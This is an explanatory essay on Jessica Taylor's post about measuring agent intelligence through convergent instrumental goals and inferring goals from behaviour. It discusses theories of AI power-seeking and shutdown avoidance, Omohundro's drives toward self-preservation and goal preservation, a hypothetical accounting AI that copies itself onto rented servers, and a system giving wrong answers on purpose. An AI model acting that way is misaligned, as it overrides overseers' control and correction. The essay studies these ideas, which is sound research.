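# Jessica Taylor's "Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals"

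## What problem does the post take up?

In "Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals", posted to the discussion site LessWrong on 11 August 2025, Jessica Taylor asks how to measure an agent's intelligence without first deciding what the agent should be trying to do, and then how to find out what it is actually trying to do. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it perceives, such as a person, a mouse or a chess program. The essay is a sketch, with small examples and conjectures but no experiments or finished theory.

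Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI and its dangers. Taylor, who preferred to discuss abstract research ideas openly, left partly out of dislike for MIRI's security policies. Taylor has since written on decision theory, the theory of agents and the foundations of mathematics.

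Taylor starts with "intelligence" in the sense of being good at knowing things, but soon moves on because people who theorise about AI usually want an intelligent agent to be good at getting things done as well. This second sense is much harder to measure. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that two excellent predictors will predict much the same things because there is only one reality to check predictions against, whereas two minds that are excellent at steering the world may steer it towards quite different outcomes. Measuring how well an agent steers therefore seems to require a view about which outcomes count as success.

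### Goals and utility functions

Decision theorists usually describe a destination with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Where the agent cannot be sure what an action will bring about, it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is the utility function. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total is a VNM agent. VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose choices between gambles follow a few consistency rules chooses as if they were maximizing this total.

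Taylor's examples are two imaginary VNM agents. The paperclip maximiser, an old thought experiment in writing on AI, has a utility function that counts paperclips. The staple maximiser has the same design but counts staples. Suppose each agent can either start its machines at once and make 100 items, or build a power station first. The station has an 80 percent chance of working, which would let the agent make 1,000 items, but if it fails the agent makes nothing. Starting at once has an expected utility of 100, while building first has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. Both agents therefore build the power station, and an observer at the construction site could not tell which was which until the machines started up.

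Paperclips are the first agent's final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake. The power station is an instrumental goal, which both agents want only as a means. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, and Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them whatever else they want. Survival is one of his examples. An agent with plans for the future can usually do more to advance them if it still exists, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

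### Universal intelligence and its fixed goal

The best-known attempt at a fully general measure is universal intelligence. Its inventors, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ (over all μ in E) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

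The agent, π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that takes the history and gives the next observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going for the agent. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward over all time never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

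The weight depends on K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Simpler environments therefore count for more, in line with Occam's razor. This is also why a specialist scores badly. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. It collects a lot of reward in chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher.

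Testing an agent across many environments also keeps luck out of its score. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" for each. Answering yes wins the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots players who say yes. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The measure is meant to score the sensible player's policy, which does better across all games despite failing in this one. Taylor likewise counts what an agent tends to achieve, even if it happens to fail in the world it actually inhabits.

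AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they wanted a definition and regard practical tests as approximations to it.

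Taylor objects to Legg and Hutter's use of reward. They had a good reason for using it, since a tester cannot explain a task to a rat or an arbitrary machine, but can give rewards until the subject works out what the task is. They also anticipated the difficulty, writing of the agent, "So in a sense its goal is fixed." They reply that this hardly matters, because the environment can attach reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else, which makes the goal flexible in a broad sense.

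But this flexibility only lets the tester set any task for an agent that wants reward. It doesn't help an agent that wants something else. For example, an environment might let an agent pull one of two levers, once. One lever gives a reward of 1, and the other gives a coil of wire. A paperclip maximiser pulls the second lever to make paperclips from the wire and scores 0, while an agent that chooses at random scores 0.5 on average. Legg and Hutter put the random agent at the bottom of their scale, setting aside agents that actively try to do badly. The paperclip maximiser scores below the random agent here, even though it isn't trying to do badly. It would score higher in environments where the same lever gave both reward and wire, but only because the two happened to coincide.

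Replacing reward with some other fixed utility function has the same problem. Taylor points out that it would be a fallacy to call a paperclip maximiser stupid for making so few staples. Giving every goal its own scale doesn't help either. With the numbers from the power station, the paperclip maximiser scores 800 on the paperclip scale and 0 on the staple scale, and the staple maximiser scores the reverse, so neither scale shows that the two are equally capable. Taylor hopes to avoid this relativism, in which there are as many intelligences as there are goals.

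The practical worry behind the objection is about inner alignment, the match between the objective that developers train an AI system on and the goal it ends up pursuing. A misaligned system can still be very effective at pursuing its own goal. In a reply to a reader under the post, Taylor described the aim as a measure that would work for misaligned systems, rather than one that rates them as unintelligent for missing the official objective. The second kind of measure would be least useful for competent misaligned systems, which people have the most reason to assess.

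Before Taylor, Gamez (2021) also argued that universal measures of intelligence have serious problems because they depend on goals and rewards, and proposed measuring a system's ability to make accurate predictions instead. That removes the goal by going back to intelligence as knowledge, but Taylor wants a measure that still includes getting things done.

### The orthogonality thesis

A measure of intelligence that builds in a goal also causes trouble for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom treats intelligence and goals as axes of a graph on which each point stands for a possible agent. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room to store a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for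 long.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". For example, a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, though it need not be easy to build. The weak form also doesn't require every design to suit every goal. Yudkowsky's example of one that doesn't is AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on its computing time and program length. It can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and no one could easily adapt it to pursue making diamonds.

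The strong form concerns how hard it is to create an agent with a given goal. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same questions about wire and factories, so it should need no extra machinery and suffer no special defects: "the agent is as tractable as the goal". Some goals are hopeless for anyone, such as making a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe come out as zero, and the strong form does not imply that a competent agent could exist for those.

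In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a September 2024 essay, Taylor restates the strong form as the claim that the code for an agent should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, give or take a constant. Suppose the intelligence takes a million bits and the paperclip goal takes 500. If a working paperclip maximiser needs about 1,000,500 bits, the strong form holds for that case. If it needs another 100,000 bits of patches to stop it from reflecting on paperclips and losing interest, the strong form fails. The weak form still holds, because the agent still exists. Taylor finds Bostrom's "in principle" ambiguous on this point, since a combination might be possible yet very unnatural.

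Testing any of these claims would mean placing agents on Bostrom's graph and looking for empty regions. That requires a scale for each axis, and the choice of scale can decide the result before anyone examines an agent. If one axis measures universal intelligence, only agents that act like reward maximisers can score at the top, so the region for highly intelligent agents that pursue paperclips instead of reward is empty. The thesis then comes out false because of the chosen measure, without any evidence about minds.

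Bostrom's own definition avoids that result. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. But a judge can't tell whether an agent chose good means without knowing its ends, so the intelligence axis now depends on the goal axis. And if the judge may assign ends after the fact, everything gets a perfect score, because a stone that lies still perfectly achieves the goal of lying still, and any agent perfectly achieves the goal of doing whatever it did.

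Some philosophers instead include reasonable ends in the definition of intelligence, which rules out a brilliant paperclip maximiser by definition. Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maximiser able to build structures that enclose a star is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. That seems right, and it counts equally against defining terms so that orthogonality is automatically true. Yudkowsky wants orthogonality to be true as a matter of fact, so intelligence and goals must each be defined without assuming it.

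The goal axis is, if anything, harder to define. A VNM agent's final goal can be found by inspecting its utility function. Taylor asks what the final goals of a mouse brain are. Food, warmth and safety from cats are the obvious candidates, but it is unclear which of these the mouse wants for its own sake, and no one has found a table of utilities in a mouse. Taylor suspects that the brain stores something more like a learned estimate of how good each situation is, which mixes ends and means. A mouse that runs towards the smell of cheese may value the smell, the cheese or the full stomach, and its ordinary behaviour fits all three.

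If the mouse's real goal is to leave descendants, and we grade it on that, then bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth by the same standard, as Legg and Hutter observe. Another option is to stop treating goals as facts about the animal. According to Matuschak's notes on the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, Sutton suggested, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of the system that way. This view is sensible for thermostats, but it is less satisfactory for placing agents on a graph, because two observers may find different goals useful for the same mouse.

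Taylor also notes that even idealised agents can have goals that are different kinds of object, with no common list that covers them all. One agent may have goals about entire histories of the universe, as some theory of physics describes them, and another may have goals about its own sensations. A mouse is not an idealised agent, and Taylor had already argued in the 2024 essay that one cannot simply assume VNM values in agents of modest intelligence, because maximising expected utility in a complicated world takes more computation than they have. The orthogonality thesis is supposed to cover "any level of intelligence", so it needs a notion of final goal that applies to mice too.

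The 2025 post returns to an argument that Taylor began a year earlier and re-examines its terms. On 16 September 2024, Taylor published a long review of *Xenosystems*, a collection of blog posts by the philosopher Nick Land, who rejects the idea that intelligence merely serves goals that come from outside it. Three days later, Taylor published *The Obliqueness Thesis* so that people could read the discussion of orthogonality without the rest of the material on Land. It argued that agents do not divide cleanly into beliefs that converge as intelligence increases and values that stay the same. Taylor openly acknowledged that the arguments for this were intuitive.

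Taylor's first step is to measure intelligence by how well an agent tends to achieve the instrumental goals useful for almost any final goal. The second is to compare agents that score equally on that measure and see whether the remaining differences in their behaviour look like differences in what they want.

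## Can intelligence be measured without choosing a goal for the agent?

Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any final goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both harness the nuclear energy in a star. The words "tends to" keep luck out of the score, as in universal intelligence, so an agent that builds a sound power station but loses it to a meteorite still gets credit.

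The idea goes back to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would develop "basic AI drives" whatever their purpose. They would try to survive, keep their desires from changing, improve themselves and acquire resources. Taylor uses Omohundro's prediction as the basis for a measure of intelligence.

Taylor finds a similar idea in Nick Land, who says intelligence produces "local extropy" and is indicated by "the avoidance of probable outcomes". Extropy is roughly order, the opposite of entropy. For example, iron ore almost never turns into a warehouse full of identical paperclips by chance, so whoever filled the warehouse must have controlled energy, tools and materials. In Taylor's terms, bringing about a sufficiently specific outcome involves pursuing convergent instrumental goals.

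Taylor does not consider the definition final and concedes that it may depend too much on the VNM picture of agency. Deciding which goals are convergent means imagining VNM agents with many different utility functions and working out what nearly all of them would pursue. A mouse then scores higher for doing what idealised maximisers would do in its place, although it may be nothing like them.

### A depot and a side room

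The following example, which is not Taylor's, illustrates the definition. An agent stands at a junction between a depot and a side room. From the depot it can reach any of three end states, A, B or C. From the side room it can reach only a fourth end state, D. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches. Each possible goal assigns each end state an independent random value between 0 and 1.

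The best end state is equally likely to be any of the four, so the depot is the right choice for three-quarters of goals. Reaching the depot is therefore instrumentally convergent. Suppose an agent values A at 0.2, B at 0.5, C at 0.3 and D at 0.9. It walks through the side room to D and gets the highest value available, but it scores zero because it never reached the depot. An agent that tosses a coin at the junction scores 0.5 on average. An agent that wants A, goes to the depot and then ends up in C by mistake scores 1.

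Averaging the score over many environments, as in universal intelligence, removes the unfairness between goals but can still rank a less competent agent above competent ones. Suppose testers build 1,000 versions of the junction and shuffle which end state lies where. The agent that prefers D now finds it beyond the depot about 750 times and scores 0.75, as does every other competent agent, whatever its favourite state. But an agent that always heads for the depot and then leaves by a random exit scores a perfect 1, even though it reaches its favourite state only a quarter of the time.

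Shuffling also assumes that an agent's favourite state is as likely to be in one place as another. If D is solitude, it may be on the path with the fewest exits in nearly every environment, and an agent that wants solitude will then score close to zero however many tests it takes. The testers would also have to weight the environments. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, knew of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. Taylor could weight environments by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, but simple environments may still favour some goals over others.

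The distribution of goals matters just as much. If 60 percent of agents like D best and the rest divide evenly among A, B and C, the side room becomes the convergent choice, even though the layout is the same. Describing the end states in more detail can have the same effect. Suppose an agent that chooses the side room can pick one of five wall colours for its final home, and each goal gives every colour its own random value. Five of the eight end states are now reached through the side room, so five-eighths of goals favour going there.

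### Power, empowerment and entropic forces

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea behind the depot into a formula. They work with Markov decision processes, models of choice made of states, actions and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. The power of a state s is

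POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the largest total discounted reward an agent can expect from s onwards, and E averages over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, the depot has a power of 0.75, which is the average of the highest of three draws, and the side room has a power of 0.5, which is the average of a single draw.

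Power is defined for states, so scoring an agent requires another step, such as averaging the power of the states it moves into. The agent that prefers D would then score 0.5 rather than zero, but it would still rank below the agent that always seeks the depot, which would score 0.75.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that power depends on the distribution. If the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. To address this, they take any distribution and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. For example, four different values can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest value is beyond the depot in 18 of these and beyond the side room in 6. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has more power than the second in at least as many reassignments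 as it has less. They use similar reasoning to show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this kind of counting. The counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much alike and value them similarly. But if so, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

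Taylor mentioned two other relatives of the definition in reply to a reader. One is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the action A gives about the later reading S′, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions. An agent at the depot can choose among three distinguishable results, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the side room it has no choice, so it has 0 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares these values with the log₂ N bits needed to identify one of N goals. Picking one of the four end states takes 2 bits, which an agent has at the junction but no longer has at the depot.

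Empowerment can be calculated without choosing a distribution of goals, but someone still has to choose the agent's sensors. If the agent can see colour and choose among five wall colours, the side room gives it 2.32 bits, more than the depot does. Empowerment also depends only on what an agent could do, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) emphasises, so an agent asleep at the depot has as much empowerment as one with a plan.

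*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) nevertheless tries empowerment as a practical test, estimating it from an agent's text interactions and treating it as a proxy for general capability. One reason, close to Taylor's, is that tests built around set tasks can miss an agent pursuing some other objective. The paper recommends using the estimate alongside task scores, particularly where no task reward is available.

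The second related theory is that of causal entropic forces, which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer published in 2013. They described intelligence as a force that pushes a system towards a greater variety of future paths. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts an example in which a cart under this force moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, because an upright pole leaves more futures open than a fallen one. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found a flaw in the mathematics. If time passes in steps and the random noise is the same in every state, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system started, so no starting point has more varied futures than another and the force is zero.

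### Do most goals favour the same means?

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. In a single choice between two acts, neither is more likely to be rational than the other. A bias appears when one act leads to further choices, as in the depot example. In a game called "Take or Wait?", Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, today's is the best for only one in ten random sets of desires, so Sia will probably wait.

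But a bias towards having more choices can favour risking death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, after surviving, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so random desires tend to favour it. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's desires, but no general bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Each of Omohundro's four drives therefore has at least one critic.

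Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a situation that offers everything another does and something extra. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since a living agent can usually get the outcomes its death would have brought by doing nothing. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, as those from more money or energy might, practically every agent will choose the situation that offers them.

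But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations can be convergent for every distribution of goals. The proof uses a choice that can be illustrated with four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, then picks at random from the other three. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't tell which option is convergent.

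Tarsney adds that almost any agent would want the power to bring about nearly any outcome, unless its prospects are already very good or seeking that power would have very serious downsides. If so, Taylor's definition should work best for agents with a real chance of gaining that much power, and worst for mice and chess programs, whose options mostly involve trade-offs.

An agent also won't necessarily try to get everything that would help it. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of a person's goals, but that doesn't mean the person would rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't think it's worth the time it would take to earn. Both use this point against arguments that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, a claim that isn't part of Taylor's definition. But the definition does score agents on what they achieve, so an agent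 scores lower when it rightly decides that a convergent goal isn't worth pursuing.

Real agents also don't get their goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two acts gives a criminal, but that tells us little about how easily the person could have become one. Similarly, the goals that evolution and training produce may favour different means from randomly drawn goals. Using a realistic distribution of goals would make Taylor's measure more informative, but also more dependent on assumptions about what agents want.

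### Objections from readers

One reader of the post objected that instrumental convergence is a theorem about intelligent agents, not a definition of intelligence. Omohundro's drives, such as gathering resources, concern games with many turns, where whatever an agent gains on one turn is available on the next. Agents can show intelligence in any game, and the reader argued that almost all games have only one turn.

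Taylor replied that long games matter more, since inventing a new technology takes many turns, but allowed that answering a maths question might take only one. A tester could measure accuracy on such questions, but would then have to call a system unintelligent if it gave wrong answers on purpose. On a hundred true-or-false questions, a system that knew every answer and always gave the wrong one would score zero, well below the 50 or so expected from guessing. Taylor wants to rate this kind of misaligned system fairly, but convergent goals can't help because a quiz has no resources to gather. Taylor suggested only that some corresponding measure might exist.

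Another reader proposed that an agent is more intelligent the broader the range of goals it can steer towards. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends a similar account of general intelligence, though without a single scale from low to high. Taylor thought the proposal "pretty close" but asked whether a paperclip maximiser can steer towards a world with few paperclips, which it would never choose to do. If it had a separate goal module, the rest of the machine could serve other goals, but not every agent need have such a module. The reader answered that "can" means that training with rewards could get the agent to achieve the goal reliably. By that definition, the agent that prefers D gets full credit, since training with different rewards would have made it go to the depot. But the score would describe what the agent could become after retraining, which may be very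 different from what it is now.

A reader who wanted a measure based on information theory suggested this one:

Capability = I(pred) + I(ctrl) − βH − S

I(pred) is the number of bits of information that the agent's internal state gives about what it will sense next, and I(ctrl) is the number that its action gives about the next state of the world. H is the size of its memory in bits, β sets the penalty for maintaining each bit, and S is how much its observations still surprise it. At the junction, the control term oddly gives 0 bits to an agent that always walks to the side room, because mutual information measures how far two things vary together and this agent's action never varies. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets 1 bit. Varied surroundings would reduce the problem, since a purposeful agent would then act differently in different places, but the formula would still count random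 variation as control.

Taylor's definition would also give a low score to a capable system that leaves resources alone, a consequence Taylor doesn't discuss. Suppose two AI systems are equally able to do a company's accounts. One stops when it finishes, while the other goes on to rent extra servers, copy itself onto them and open a bank account. By Taylor's definition the second is more intelligent, even though the first could have done all the same things. Developers who trained a system to keep to its budget and accept shutdown would lower its score without making it any less able. The score might still help to estimate how much of the world an agent is likely to take over, but it depends on the agent's goals as well as its ability. This is also a problem for the second step of Taylor's plan, which looks for goals in the differences between equally intelligent agents. The two accounting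 systems differ mainly in their goals, but the plan wouldn't compare them because their scores are unequal.

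## How could an agent's goals be recovered from what it does?

Taylor starts with an agent architecture, a set of possible programs that share a design and differ in their settings. Each program gets an intelligence score based on something like its tendency to achieve convergent instrumental goals. Taylor then checks whether programs with equal scores behave differently and, if they do, whether something like a final goal or a utility function would describe the differences.

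Decision theorists usually assume that an agent has a utility function and work out what it will do. Taylor works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to goals, and calls this reverse-engineering. For example, the paperclip and staple maximisers start making different objects only late in the universe's life. An observer who knew nothing about utility functions could record that difference, and it matches the difference in their goals. The result might be less clear for mice, because equally intelligent mice might differ in boldness or appetite, and researchers would then have to ask how much these traits resemble final goals.

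### A value function with no reward

Taylor's main illustration is an agent that stores a value function, which gives each state a number for how good it is to be there, counting what it leads to. The agent lives in a Markov decision process, and its values must obey one rule:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ t(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here t(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The value of a state is the expected value of the next state when the agent takes a best action, which it always does. This rule is a simplified Bellman equation, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The usual version adds a reward for each state and discounts later rewards. Taylor leaves out both, so no part of the agent is labelled as its goal. Taylor told a reader that this was one reason for using value functions, since they cover means as well as ends.

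The example has three states: start, left and right. From start, one action leads to left and the other to right, and the agent then stays where it is. The rule allows any values for left and right, because each leads only to itself. Suppose V(left) = 3 and V(right) = 5. Then V(start) must be 5, and the agent goes right. Raising V(start) to 6 breaks the rule, since no next state is worth 6. Raising V(left) to 7 is allowed if V(start) also rises to 7, and the agent then goes left.

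We could call the values of left and right the agent's utility function and derive V(start) from them. Taylor points out that this is an interpretation, because the agent stores three numbers and doesn't mark any of them as final. Cycles make the numbers harder to interpret. Suppose, in an example that isn't in the post, that an agent can walk back and forth between a hall and a porch, or leave the hall for a garden worth 4 and stay there. The rule requires the hall and the porch to have the same value, at least 4. If both are worth 10, the agent paces between them forever, although each is worth 10 only because it leads to the other. It is unclear whether pacing is this agent's final goal or an error in its values.

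The model also has two limits that Taylor doesn't discuss. First, obeying the rule doesn't guarantee intelligence. If every state has a value of 4, the rule holds everywhere and all actions tie, so the agent may do anything. Second, choices reveal less than the stored numbers do. An agent that goes right shows only that it values right at least as much as left, so V(right) could be 5 or 5,000. Gambles reveal a bit more, because if the agent prefers a third state to a coin toss between left and right, that state is worth at least the midpoint of their values. But no choice reveals the zero point or the units of the scale.

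### Changing a goal without lowering intelligence

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that no argument would persuade every possible mind. If one physical system does X after hearing an argument, it should be possible to specify another that does Y after hearing the same argument.

Taylor responds that changing a zig to a zag can easily change an agent's intelligence. For example, a programmer might make an agent dig a ditch and fill it in again under certain conditions. Such an agent is possible, but it wastes time and energy and so achieves fewer convergent instrumental goals. Taylor adds that changing a single value can make the value function invalid, which can also lead to wasteful behaviour. In the three-state model, raising V(start) alone does no harm, because no state leads to start. But suppose we add an earlier state from which the agent can go either to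 start or to a room worth 5.5, where it can stay. If V(start) is 6 instead of 5, the agent goes to start and gets only 5. A safer change is to raise V(left) and then update the values of the states that lead to it, which can alter the agent's choice while keeping its values consistent.

Taylor describes the agents with a given intelligence score as a level set, like the points at one height on a contour line. The hard part is finding changes to an agent that don't lower its score. One therefore can't change an agent's decisions one at a time and assume that only its goal has changed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose argument requires only that a mind that decides differently exists.

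Even a change that obeys the rule can alter the score. Raising V(D) above the other values, and updating the values of the states before D, makes an agent that liked A best choose the side room at the junction between the depot and the side room. Its value function is still valid, but its score falls from 1 to 0. The valid value functions are therefore not the same as a level set, and a researcher would have to work out both.

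### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

The post raises a problem that researchers have studied for decades in value learning, where a machine infers what people or other agents want, though it proposes no method for doing this. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal, much like the constant value function.

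People don't behave optimally, and their mistakes are often systematic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Suppose a driver turns right. The driver may want to go right and be good at choosing, or want to go left and always choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Watching the driver at more junctions doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the driver would do in every situation.

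Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably recover an agent's goals either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. The driver may have no preferences and just happen to drive that way, or may want only to perform exactly the actions they perform. A sensible explanation has to include details of human error. In one experiment, for example, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

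Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

Measuring intelligence first, as Taylor proposes, doesn't by itself stop us from mistaking a competent agent for an incompetent one with the opposite goal. Suppose someone claims that the paperclip maximiser hates paperclips and always chooses the worst plan by its own standards. It would still build the same power stations and factories, so it would get the same high score. To reject this explanation, we have to assume that agents that are good at achieving convergent instrumental goals are also good at pursuing their final goals. That is reasonable, since it would be strange for an agent to be good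 at gathering energy but always use it against its own goal. But it is a normative assumption, and it doesn't follow from the score. It also doesn't rule out the explanation that the agent wants only to do exactly what it does, since such an agent would achieve its goal perfectly.

### Different beliefs and values, same choices

Even if we assume an agent is perfectly rational, we can't separate what it wants from what it believes by looking only at its behaviour. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor shows that one can change an agent's probabilities and then adjust its utilities so that it makes the same choices. Here is an example with two people deciding whether to take an umbrella.

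| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Utility in rain with umbrella | 6 | 3 |
| Utility in rain without umbrella | 0 | 0 |
| Utility in dry weather with umbrella | 4 | 4 |
| Utility in dry weather without umbrella | 8 | 8 |
| Expected utility with umbrella | 5 | 3⅓ |
| Expected utility without umbrella | 4 | 2⅔ |

Compared with the first walker, the second gives rain twice as much weight relative to dry weather but gets half as much utility from every rainy outcome. The second's expected utilities are therefore two-thirds of the first's, so both take the umbrella. They would also make the same decision in any other choice. A weather forecast changes both walkers' beliefs, but the second still gives rain twice the relative weight. A bet on rain doesn't distinguish them either, because the second gets half as much utility from winnings when it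 rains. Taylor adds that one could even give all agents the same utility function and explain every difference in their behaviour by their beliefs.

Knowing that an agent is intelligent might help. If it rains on half of all days and both walkers are known to be good forecasters, the second description is probably wrong. But this works only for beliefs that an observer can check. Two intelligent agents may disagree about something that no evidence could settle, and their behaviour then fits more than one combination of beliefs and values.

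### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way to identify goals from behaviour that rules out some of the useless explanations. An agent's policy, the rule by which it acts, has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

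C measures complexity, including program length, computing time and memory. D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point, ζ₀, which favours simple environments. The idea is that a goal is a good explanation if it is much simpler than any program that could achieve it equally well.

Suppose the beliefs and goal of a chess program have a total complexity of 1,000, and the simplest program that plays equally well has a complexity of 1,000,000. Then g is 999,000. If we say the program's goal is to make exactly the moves it makes, the goal is about as complex as the program, and g is close to zero. If we say its goal is to lose, g can't be large either, because every other policy would do at least as well, including one that resigns at once.

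Kosoy's definition thus assumes that an agent does well at its goal, and it determines intelligence and goals together, whereas Taylor measures intelligence first. Kosoy also conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, meaning that any two good explanations would call for nearly the same behaviour, but later said that the formal version was probably false and that another version might work.

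MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's view that we should attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict it. They compare two predictions of its behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a given utility function with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The other assumes that it acts completely at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in accuracy:

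MEG = E[log P(action | goal)] − log(1 / number of actions)

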